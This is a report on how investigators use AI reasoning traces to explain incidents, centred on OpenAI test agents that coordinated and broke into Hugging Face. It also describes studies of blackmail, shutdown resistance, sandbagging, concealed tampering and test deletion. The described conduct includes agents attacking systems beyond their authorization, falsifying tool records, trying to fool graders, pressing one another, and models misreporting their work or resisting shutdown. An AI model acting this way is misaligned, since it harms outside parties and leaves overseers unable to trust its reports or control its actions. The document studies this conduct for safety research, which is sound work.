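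Article 73 helps protect evidence by requiring a provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the incident's causes. For an agent, such alterations could include changing its instructions or replacing the model.

A business that loses a database will rarely be able to use any of these rules to obtain the trace. It would need a contract that requires the developer to preserve the reasoning after an accident and decrypt it for an investigator.

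## What did reasoning traces establish in the Hugging Face investigation?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI later gave three outside researchers about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. Outside investigators seldom get to read raw reasoning, and having it makes this case a good test of what traces can establish about a real incident.

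### What happened

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. In each task, the agent has to use a specified software weakness to retrieve a secret piece of text called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full abilities. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, no model has solved 198 of the 898, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. Stuck agents looked for other ways to pass. On July 8, some discovered they could leave notes for each other on a server that supplied them all with software.

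*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files over this improvised message board, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on July 20.

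About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and didn't intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, though OpenAI had turned off its usual cybersecurity filters for the test.

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits in July and August and spoke with nine of its researchers.

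### Whether the investigators had the right transcripts

On the first visit, OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts. It had chosen them by searching for signs of particular steps in the break-in, such as mentions of the weaknesses the agents had used. Such a search finds agents that took steps OpenAI already knew about, but it can miss others that took part. OpenAI also gave the investigators a copy of the message board, which they could compare with the transcripts.

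During the second visit, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators traced only three of those to an agent. A more thorough search by OpenAI traced six. OpenAI then tested about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for matches the search had missed, the first set of transcripts probably held about 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators couldn't have discovered this from the transcripts alone.

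For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and collected the ExploitGym transcripts from July 7 to 13 that contained a reference to the message board. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. The investigators then drew another 100 messages at random and had AI agents search for their authors.

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the exact action that wrote the message | 93 |
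| Found the likely author, but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in the final set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. The numbers support this, because if agents outside the set had written 5% of the messages, a random sample of 100 would include at most one of theirs only about 4% of the time. But the test is based on messages, so it is less informative about agents that read the board and rarely posted.

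The six messages without a matching action point to a different gap. Most transcripts are missing a small amount of activity, so the investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board. Some transcripts end too early, and others lost a stretch when the agent's container, the isolated computer environment it worked in, was reset to an earlier state. After one reset, an agent wrote in its reasoning that it was seeing messages it had sent but didn't remember sending.

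The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw the real time, for example in the output of a command. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbors. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The estimates were reliable enough to establish the general course of the attack, but not always which of two agents had an idea first.

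From the larger set, the investigators learned that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared often in the messages, was the name of an agent that had sent hundreds of assignments to others. They had previously taken it for a stage in a joint project. They also learned only on the third visit that agents had succeeded in altering records of their own tool calls.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The agents' reasoning and messages point to a less obvious explanation than stealing answers, which is what their actions alone would probably suggest. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without completing the tasks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, which led them to believe that a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness.

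As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI used no such grader, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated. Because the agents didn't know this, they spent days trying to find out how the supposed grader worked and how to fool it. Many hoped to find clues in Hugging Face's private data.

This false belief is probably the most useful thing the traces revealed, because a list of commands couldn't have shown it. The evidence for it is stronger than one agent's stated reason would be, because the belief appears in many agents' reasoning and in their messages to each other, and it explains why agents that already had the right answers kept looking for something else.

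The motives of individual agents are less certain. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label every motive it found, so an agent could have several.

| Motive in the agent's transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Getting information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
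| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment or a division of labor | 25 |
| Resetting the software the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The counts add up to 367, an average of between three and four motives per agent. When asked for one main motive per agent, GPT-5.6 Sol labeled about 60% of the agents as trying to understand the scorer and about 30% as trying to find solutions or other runs. These two motives are hard to separate, since an agent might look for a record of another run to get that run's solution or to learn about scoring. The investigators say they had no time to inspect these labels carefully.

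OpenAI describes the motive differently, saying that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online" and attacked to steal answers. The labels partly support both accounts. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the solutions better wouldn't stop an agent that already had its flag and was trying to find out how a grader would check it.

The labels also can't show which motive produced the decision to join. One possible test was to restart the agents from a point in their logs with a note that nobody would read their transcripts. The investigators couldn't run this test on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model and wouldn't let researchers use it.

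The figure for helping other agents may understate how much the agents influenced one another. More than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board joined the attack, most soon after another agent showed that it could work. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added "task impossible, peers doing it" and continued. Others may have been influenced by their peers without writing it down. The shared belief about the grader could also explain why so many joined, and the transcripts don't show how much each factor contributed.

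Other causes came from training, which the outside investigators had agreed not to examine. OpenAI found that agents had been using improvised channels during the main model's training, and that training had reinforced the habit. It thinks this probably made the idea of a message board come more easily. Yet when agents found the board, they often wrote as if the discovery surprised them. One wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". An agent's surprise may accurately record what it found that day, but an investigator can't learn from it why the model was so ready to use the board.

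### What the agents knew and intended

The transcripts are better evidence of what the agents knew. Wijk and colleagues found that several agents stated that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," where HF stands for Hugging Face. That agent had correctly identified which systems it was allowed to attack.

The traces are weaker evidence of how many agents knew this. The search for such statements covered only 10 to 30 transcripts from the first set. It found no agent that had concluded the attack was allowed, but a sample that small could easily miss a minority. If one agent in ten had believed it had permission, a random sample of 10 would include no such agents about 35% of the time, and a sample of 30 about 4% of the time.

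Some agents acted on their doubts. One decided that another agent's activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to request access, and asked the board for consent. It dropped the idea after a second agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). The investigators found that such concerns rarely limited what agents did.

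Reasoning can establish what an agent planned without establishing that it carried out the plan. One agent had promised to run an experiment that would gather information for the others but would probably make it fail its own task. When it hesitated, another agent pressed it to keep its word. In its reasoning, it weighed the loss against the benefit to the group and decided to go ahead. The investigators wrote up the case after leaving OpenAI's offices, and they couldn't tell from their notes whether the agent had run the experiment.

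The traces sometimes contradicted what an agent told others. Late in the incident, agents began adding cryptographic signatures to important messages so that others could confirm the sender. One agent acted on a signed message and announced that it had done so on signed authority. In its reasoning, it had considered whether to verify the signature, then apparently went ahead without doing so. Anyone reading only the message board would have assumed that the agent had checked.

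Agents almost never wrote about telling a human what was going on. A search of all the transcripts returned 10 possible cases, of which the investigators counted 3 to 6 as real. None of those agents went on to tell a human. One had found exposed credentials and wrote that reporting them wasn't its task. Another considered notifying someone but noted that it had no user to tell.

The investigators could use tool calls and messages to check that the agents didn't alert anyone. The claim that the agents hardly ever considered alerting anyone is weaker, because it relies on what is missing from the traces.

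The same caution applies to whether the agents tried to deceive people. They wrote openly about fooling the automated scorer, and often about getting past automated security checks, but their reasoning contains only rare and weak signs of trying to deceive humans. Their openness about the scorer shows that they didn't keep every deception out of their reasoning, but as in the hint tests, it doesn't guarantee that they were equally open about other subjects.

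In at least one case, the actions were better evidence than the reasoning. An agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and described the change as temporary diagnostics. The proposal's records include this false description, so an investigator can recognize it as deceptive even if the agent never wrote that it meant to deceive.

### When the tool records are false

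Some of the tool-call records were false, though investigators would normally trust these more than the reasoning beside them. Agents that expected a grader to read their transcripts developed ways to make a transcript show a different command from the one the computer ran, or to change the output it showed. The investigators found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set.

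In one test, the transcript shows a simple command with output that the command couldn't have produced. The agent's next lines of reasoning express excitement that the substitution had worked. Investigators usually check the reasoning trace against tool records, but here the trace helped to expose a false tool record.

All the alterations the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. They looked for subtler ones and found none. They point out that these tests are far short of tampering that leaves no trace, so they would expect to have seen attempts in between if agents had got that far. This is reasonable, but their search missed some alterations they knew about from other evidence, so the true number is probably higher than 96.

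Agents also wanted to remove things their transcripts had already recorded. Some deleted log files, but those files were separate from the transcripts the investigators received. The investigators found no case in which an agent changed an earlier part of its transcript, though they can't rule it out.

OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues say that agents altered outputs in the transcripts they were given. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a different log, but neither report explains the difference. Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen OpenAI's report when they published theirs. Anyone relying on such a transcript would need to ask which log it came from and whether the agent could have affected it.

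The agents don't seem to have falsified their chain of thought to fool the scorer, since a search of the full set found no agent writing about doing so. This is odd, as a grader that could read their commands might well have read their reasoning too. The investigators suggest the model may have learned during training that graders don't look at reasoning, because OpenAI tries not to train on it. The agents may also have got that idea from the ExploitGym paper.

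The search result is weak evidence by itself, because a model that falsified its reasoning might not mention doing so in its traces. The detailed plans to cheat that the agents wrote in their traces are better evidence, because an agent cleaning up its reasoning for a grader would presumably have removed those first.

The agents thought about what their transcripts would contain. Many avoided looking at the calculated flag for their own task, and some warned newcomers not to look, because they believed a grader would search for the first place it appeared. They could therefore change their behavior because they expected someone to read the record. If they had also expected the grader to read their reasoning, they might have reasoned much less openly.

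### Who actually read the traces

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. The three investigators couldn't read 1,300 of them in six days, so they gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. They estimate that this used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. The investigators read some passages themselves, usually ones an agent had picked out.

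The investigators had the raw traces but relied on another model's account of most of them. Like summaries, these accounts can be wrong. Wijk and colleagues report that one agent overlooked a large amount of data while making a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They took a while to notice some of these errors.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to accept the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Its write-up of the malicious change to Hugging Face's code did not make clear that the agent had acted deceptively. Wijk told a reporter that the analysis was "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. This tendency is likely to make agents' motives look better than they were.

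Another problem is that the analyst, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. They also worried that reading about agents working together might make it more likely to side with those agents. A second model from another developer could have provided some check, at least on the most important findings.

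The main findings from the reasoning therefore rest on different amounts of checking.

| Question | Transcripts searched | What limits the result |
|---|---|---|
| Why did agents join the attack? | 100 from the busiest hour | The investigators had no time to inspect the labels carefully |
| Did agents know it was out of scope? | 10 to 30 from the first set | The later searches of the full set didn't cover this question |
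| Did agents consider telling humans? | Full set | Some of the 10 hits were false, leaving 3 to 6 |
| Did agents try to evade security checks? | First and full sets | The investigators had no time to read much of the full results, so their examples come from the first set |
| Did agents alter tool records? | Full set | The search missed some known cases |
| Did agents plan to falsify their reasoning? | Full set | A model might do this without writing about it |

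The human readers also couldn't understand some passages. The agents wrote in a clipped style full of abbreviations and invented names, and a line often made sense only to someone who had read a long stretch before it. In their paraphrases, the investigators marked the phrases they weren't sure of and replaced some with "unknown". In one passage, an agent seemed to doubt whether a method of altering records would work, but the investigators were too unsure of the meaning to paraphrase it.

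The private version of the report that the investigators gave OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property, so the investigators had to paraphrase the rest. Outsiders can't check those paraphrases or tell whether the thirty excerpts are typical of the 1,300 transcripts.

### What OpenAI's own report adds

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, August 26. At 38 pages, it is shorter than the 91-page outside report, but it covers a longer period. It traces the agents' use of the shared server back to the spring and follows their activity inside OpenAI's systems until July 19.

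OpenAI also used AI tools to review the reasoning and actions in millions of earlier runs from training, which the outside investigators couldn't examine. It found that cheating and attempts to explore systems the agents had no permission to use both became more common during the training that led to the main model. The overall rate of unauthorized messages between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply.

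One example shows how this could happen. An agent that had to rebuild a piece of software without seeing the original found a way to reach it, copied it and received a reward, so training reinforced the behavior. Transcripts from July alone couldn't have revealed this history, so investigators who want to know how a model came to behave as it did will need transcripts from its training.

However, OpenAI presents this evidence as rates and summaries. It quotes a short note that an agent left for others in May, but none of the agents' reasoning word for word. Readers therefore have to trust its categories, and the most important ones are hard to define because, as OpenAI itself says, finding a shortcut is sometimes exactly what a good agent should do. If OpenAI quoted a few passages that it counted as cheating and a few that it counted as clever, readers could judge where it drew the line.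 The outside report has its own restrictions, but its thirty excerpts at least let readers compare some of the conclusions with the original words.

OpenAI also claims that its current system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, since the agents described their plans openly. But OpenAI says it had the benefit of hindsight when it improved its ability to find this kind of behavior, so a test on a new kind of incident would be better evidence that the monitor works.

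### The terms of the inquiry and what METR did next

OpenAI set many of the terms on which outsiders could read the traces. The Indian Express criticized the company for dictating those terms, limiting the inquiry to the week of the attack and allowing the researchers into its offices for only a few days. The agreed period actually began on June 26, but nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. OpenAI could also remove any information that wasn't already public. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes it.

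Wijk and colleagues also say they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their decisions while drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions. They praise OpenAI for sharing unredacted transcripts and inviting them back twice, and the later visits filled serious gaps in the first set of evidence.

METR had earlier published a framework for investigating incidents of this kind. Six of the seven questions in the OpenAI inquiry resemble questions from that framework, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether ExploitGym itself had contributed. The inquiry left out three topics from the framework:

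- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behavior and how to correct it

An investigator could hardly have answered any of these questions from one week of traces. The first would require transcripts from other periods, the second new experiments, and the third training records.

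METR's next inquiry has broader terms. Anthropic engaged it to investigate the four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that METR would have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and that employees would be free to share confidential information with it. By comparison, CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* describes METR's access to OpenAI's data as "some but not full". Anthropic announced the agreement on September 9. It runs for an initial eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

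In the Hugging Face case, the main OpenAI model was unavailable, so investigators had no later explanation from it to compare with its traces. Anthropic, however, could question its model about the incident the company had just disclosed, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a machine belonging to an outside organization in January 2026.

SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that in 1% of the blocks of reasoning from the run, clustered around one point, the model considered that the machine might belong to an unrelated third party. The article also reports that when Anthropic questioned the model later, it said 79% of the time that the machine was a target built for the exercise and 21% of the time that the machine was real but still part of the exercise. It never said that the machine probably belonged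 to an outsider.

The two records are consistent, because a model can briefly consider a possibility and then reject it. But an investigator who had only the later answers would have missed the doubt. The trace was better evidence of what the model had considered, though the doubt was such a small part of it that a summary could easily have left it out.

Even so, Anthropic relied too heavily on traces in its first account of the other three incidents, taking the models' statements that they were in a simulation as proof that they believed it. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* quotes Anthropic's admission that it should have avoided strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". After further tests, Anthropic concluded that the models had been willing to risk harm to finish the task and had discounted evidence that the systems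 were real.

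## How can an investigator test whether a stated reason was the real one?

An investigator can treat each reason in a trace as a hypothesis to test, which avoids Anthropic's mistake of taking a model's stated beliefs at face value. For the shop's agent, the investigator would rerun the incident with a different table name and count how often the agent still deletes the table.

### How to rerun an incident

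The investigator starts by reading the whole transcript and listing possible causes, including some that the model never mentioned. For the shop, the list might include the table's name, its size, the vague instruction and the time of the last change, which was easy to miss.

The investigator next restores the run to a point before the deletion, with the same model, instructions, tools and database contents, and lets the model continue. Models pick each token partly at random, so the continuations differ, and the investigator has to repeat the run many times and count how many continuations include the deletion. Researchers call this resampling. Finally, the investigator changes one factor, repeats the runs and compares the two deletion rates.

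The investigator has to make the change before any text that depends on it. If they rename the table but keep the reasoning about "orders_copy", the context will contain a contradiction, and the model may respond to that instead of the new name. To test the name, the investigator should restart the run from a point before the agent received the list of tables.

Where the investigator restarts a run can greatly change the result. In one experiment, the open model Kimi K2.5 cheated at a number-guessing task in 6 of 99 runs. When researchers had it continue from the first paragraph of reasoning in one of the cheating runs, it cheated in 25 of 29 runs. Restarting at the beginning shows how likely an agent was to do harm when it received the task, while restarting later shows how likely it was once it had begun to reason in a particular way.

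### Changing the table's name

Suppose the investigator restarts the shop's agent just before it receives the list of tables, and runs each of three versions 200 times. In one version, the table has its correct name, "orders". In another, it keeps the misleading name, but software removes the sentence that cites the name as soon as the model writes it.

| Version | Deletions in 200 runs | Rate | Drop from the unchanged version | 95% interval for the drop |
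|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 124 | 62% | | |
| Correct table name | 16 | 8% | 54 points | 46 to 62 |
| Sentence about the name removed | 116 | 58% | 4 points | −6 to 14 |

The intervals come from the formula

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two deletion rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs. For the corrected name, this gives 0.54 ± 0.077.

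A drop of 54 points is far too large to be chance, so the name strongly affected whether the agent deleted the table. At least 54 ÷ 62, or about 87%, of the deletions depended on the name, according to the formula that Bürger and colleagues used for the thyroid records. If the original run was typical of the reruns, there was at least an 87% chance that the deletion in the actual incident depended on the name.

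This doesn't make the name the only cause. A confirmation step might have prevented just as many deletions, and the deletions may also have depended on the vague instruction. The correct name removes a misleading clue, but it also shows that the table holds orders. The investigator could separate these effects by trying a neutral name such as "table_17". If the agent still deleted the table about 60% of the time, the word "copy" would have mattered less than the lack of any sign that the table held orders.

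Removing the sentence had no clear effect, and an investigator who ran only that test might wrongly conclude that the name didn't matter. The agent could still see the name in the tool output, so it could act on the name without the sentence or write the same thought again. The test measures the effect of writing the reason down, while renaming the table measures the effect of the name itself. The interval also includes drops of up to 14 points, so the sentence may have had some effect.

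### Testing sentences in the reasoning

Sentence tests are still useful for finding where a decision took shape. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, restarted a model at each sentence of its reasoning and generated 100 continuations with the sentence and 100 without it. When the model wrote something close to the original sentence again, they left that run out, since it couldn't show what happened without the idea. They then measured how far the final answers differed:

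importance = sum over all outcomes of P × ln(P ÷ Q),

where P is the share of runs with a given outcome when the sentence is missing, and Q is the share when it is present. The result is 0 if the sentence makes no difference. In the shop's example, the same calculation gives about 0.003 for removing the sentence and 0.65 for correcting the name.

Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt had more effect than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. An older method, which stops the model after each sentence and forces it to answer, gives calculations the most weight. The calculations change the answer at that moment, but an earlier plan may have made them almost inevitable. An investigator should therefore look beyond the last line before a harmful command. If the shop's agent had earlier written "start with the largest table", that line might have mattered more than the last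 one.

The main results come from only 20 traces, in which a 14-billion-parameter model worked on ten mathematics problems. Agents that manage databases may behave differently.

An idea removed from a reasoning trace can come back later in the trace. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) kept removing an idea until it stopped coming back, and called the number of attempts its resilience. They then measured the idea's effect using only runs in which it never reappeared.

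They applied this to a test in which an AI assistant learns from company emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to wipe the assistant that afternoon. Some models threaten to expose the affair. Their reasoning may include statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which looks like a clear confession of motive.

In four open models, statements about survival were the easiest kind to remove and had almost no effect on the blackmail. Their importance was about 0.001 to 0.003, roughly as small as the change from 62% to 58% in the shop's example. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had more effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival were largely rationalizations, but don't claim to have ruled out self-preservation as a motive. As with the table's name, a model could respond to the threat without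 writing about it. To test whether the threat affected the model, an investigator would need to change the emails so that nobody planned to wipe the assistant.

The study also shows why an investigator shouldn't just write new sentences into a trace. When the researchers inserted handwritten expressions of doubt or ethical concern, the blackmail rate barely changed. Sentences from other models or other runs also had little effect. The researchers then had the model generate many possible next sentences and chose ones that expressed the same idea. These had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail. If the shop's investigator typed "this table might be live" into the trace and the agent ignored it, the agent's own doubts might still have made a difference.

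Sentences that usually come before an action can also mislead an investigator. In a separate test, a model decided whether to interview job applicants. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a rejection 99% of the time, but it had hardly any effect on the decision because the earlier reasoning had already settled it.

Sometimes no single sentence in the reasoning is decisive. Macar and colleagues took traces in which a professor's hint had changed the answer without appearing in the reasoning. They gave the model longer and longer portions of these traces without the hint. Across 40 questions, the chance of the hinted answer usually rose gradually as the portions grew. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. An investigator who removes one sentence at a time could easily miss an influence like this, but removing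 the hint and rerunning the model from the start would reveal it.

### Why did models resist shutdown?

A dispute over motives began when Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, reported that models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown. The models were solving math problems when they learned that asking for the next one would shut down their machine, so the sabotage looked like self-preservation.

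Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tested that explanation in a similar setup with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers first read the model's reasoning. When the model didn't comply despite an advance warning, it wrote about finishing its task or saving its progress. They then changed the instructions and the timing of the shutdown, and ran each version 1,000 times.

| Version | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
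|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown has priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The 93% of runs in which Gemini failed to comply may include actions other than sabotaging the shutdown, because the researchers counted anything but compliance as a failure, even an attempt to submit its answers early. The clear instructions also worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each. A perfect score in 1,000 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

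Google DeepMind concluded that the conflicting instructions explained the behavior, and that this setup provided little evidence of a survival drive. It didn't rule out a mild preference for staying on.

Palisade had also tried clearer instructions. Its *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that OpenAI's reasoning models still sometimes resisted when told that allowing shutdown took priority over any other instruction. Palisade's wording also worked less well when Google DeepMind tried it in its own setup. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. It reports that models were less likely to obey the instruction when it appeared in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, than in the user's message. A result for one wording may therefore not hold for another that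 seems to mean the same thing.

Readers of Google DeepMind's article raised a more basic objection. One argued that a model might realize that avoiding shutdown helps it achieve its goal, and allow shutdown only because an explicit instruction outweighs that reasoning. Its compliance would then not show that the motive had never existed. One of the article's defenders replied that a wish to finish the particular task was enough to explain the results, without any general drive to survive.

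This is a good objection to the tests with clearer instructions. The version that shuts the model down after the task is better evidence, because it removes the conflict without telling the model what to prioritize. Gemini's compliance in that version is evidence against a strong wish to survive for its own sake. But it also fits the reader's explanation, since a model that has finished its task no longer needs to stay on.

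The shop's investigator could make a similar mistake by adding the instruction "never delete a table without asking" and watching the deletions stop. That would show that the instruction is a useful fix, but not why the agent had deleted the table.

### Telling a bad motive from a mistake

Some researchers use "model incrimination" to mean working out whether a model that did something alarming had a harmful motive or was merely confused. To practise, they built several artificial situations and investigated how mostly open models behaved in them.

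In one experiment, DeepSeek-R1 found a note from an earlier copy of itself. The copy had made a test too easy so that nobody could properly assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. When asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 hid the tampering in 46.9% of runs. In its reasoning, it often argued that it was the same model as the note's writer and so should act consistently with it.

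When the researchers changed the note's writer to a whistleblowing developer, the rate fell to 7.4%. R1 expressed doubts about the note at similar rates in both versions (12.2% for its earlier copy and 16.6% for the developer), so lower trust in the developer probably doesn't explain the drop. The researchers also repeatedly removed R1's sentences about the shared identity, which lowered the rate from 46.9% to 33.0%. Both tests support the reason R1 gave, though changing the note's writer had a much larger effect than removing those sentences.

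A model can also give real reasons but misjudge their importance. Kimi K2.5 was asked to improve an email to investors for a company whose main client used its product to monitor and target an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, it added a warning to the email. When asked to justify its edits, it mentioned protecting investors and complying with the law more often than ethics. But removing the ethical problem lowered the rate of warnings to 35%, while removing the risk to investors or the legal concerns lowered it by only about ten points.

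Testing one factor at a time can also hide a cause. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden reduced the warnings only from 65% to 59%. After the researchers removed several other reasons for concern, the same change reduced them from 19% to 3%. The country seems to have mattered more once the model had fewer other reasons to object. If the shop's table was misleadingly named and unusually large, and either alone would have led the agent to delete it, changing only the name would have little effect. The investigator should therefore test the two factors together as well as separately.

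A change meant to test one influence can also introduce another. When researchers presented the number-guessing task to another model, Kimi K2 Thinking, as a casual game instead of a formal test, its cheating fell from 76.8% to 56.5%. But the traces showed that the casual version led the model to look for a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating, so the formality of the test may have mattered more than the 20-point drop suggests. Reading the new traces is the best way to catch such side effects.

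The most disputed case involved deliberate underperformance. Models read in a file that if they scored above 50% on an arithmetic test, the developers would remove their knowledge of the subject instead of deploying them. R1's reasoning showed confusion about whether the user wanted a low score. The researchers made two separate changes to remove this confusion, and the deliberate mistakes nearly disappeared in both R1 and OpenAI's o3. They concluded that confusion explained almost all of the behavior.

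A researcher who had worked on the anti-scheming study by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues objected to the conclusion about o3. He argued that investigators who tried enough changes could probably always find one that made misconduct disappear, and then blame the misconduct on confusion. In his team's tests, o3 underperformed when a high score threatened its deployment or its knowledge, but not when the consequences were unrelated to either. The same pattern also appeared under several instructions that left out the sentence the other researchers considered confusing.

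The researchers accepted that their statement about o3 was too strong, but stood by their conclusion about R1, whose full reasoning they could read. The disagreement shows why an investigator needs a test for which the competing explanations predict different results, and why the investigator should write down those predictions before seeing any data.

In the shop's case, the investigator could add a plain warning to the tool output that customers were using the table at that moment. If the agent had overlooked the time of the last change, it should now delete the table much less often. The warning should make less difference if the agent had recognized the danger and deleted the table anyway to finish the job.

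### Evidence from inside the model

Reruns can show that a circumstance affected an agent, but they can't directly show what the model represented internally without writing it down. White-box evidence can help. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports on the model's abilities and risks, uses several kinds. One tool breaks activations into features, patterns that researchers label by looking at the texts that trigger them most strongly. Another, an activation verbalizer, is a language model that turns activations into a written description.

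In one training task, the model had to make five failing software tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file was different from modifying one. It then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The model never wrote about being graded, but the verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of the tokens, and they included worry about a penalty for deleting tests.

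The feature tool found signs that the model represented its action as breaking a rule, but none that it was thinking about a grader. Anthropic trusts the verbalizer here and suspects that the feature tool had no feature for graders. But Anthropic didn't test whether thoughts about grading had any effect on the deletion. The verbalizer's output is therefore evidence that the trace left out a consideration, but not evidence that the consideration caused the deletion.

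White-box evidence can also support an innocent explanation. In another run, the model was told not to read records that contained the answer to its task, but it wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests it found the answer by accident. After it saw the answer, features related to cheating became active, and it made its reported result look less precise to avoid suspicion.

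An investigator who finds a feature active can't tell from its label alone whether it encouraged the model's action or restrained it. In a session where Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials, a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active. When Anthropic's researchers artificially strengthened the feature, a technique called steering, the model often refused to continue. When they weakened it, the model used ordinary methods without considering the risky one. Both changes reduced the search for credentials.

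Anthropic also combined steering with reruns in an experiment similar to the shop's case. It took real coding sessions in which Claude had done something destructive without permission, cut each one off just before the act, and had Mythos Preview continue. Strengthening patterns associated with calm made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Strengthening patterns associated with frustration or caution had the opposite effect. If a similar pattern contributed to the shop's deletion, it would be unlikely to appear in the agent's trace. Anthropic ran these tests on an early version of the model, in which the problem was more pronounced than in the released version.

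### How reliable is white-box evidence?

A model's suspicion that it is being tested is the best-measured example of something missing from traces. Anthropic removed test conversations that openly mentioned evaluation and examined each of the model's turns in the rest. It found signs of suspicion, mostly unwritten, in 7.6% of those turns, and another 9.4% were too ambiguous to classify. For comparison, it examined about 2,700 turns from real internal coding sessions and found unwritten suspicion in seven (roughly 0.3%).

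The low figure for real sessions suggests that the verbalizer doesn't report test awareness everywhere. But these are detection rates, not error rates, because nobody knows in which turns the model suspected a test. A simpler tool for detecting suspicion was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.

A causal test gives stronger evidence. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal patterns for test awareness, misaligned behavior increased moderately, mainly helping users with harmful requests, with limited effects on deception and self-preservation. Some good behavior in tests may therefore depend on the model recognizing a test, even if its trace gives only ethical reasons. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a possible example, in which Claude Opus 4.6 refused to blackmail an engineer and gave an ethical justification while its activations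 suggested it suspected a test.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how Anthropic trains one type of verbalizer. One model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which they measure as

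share recovered = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance from the mean activation).

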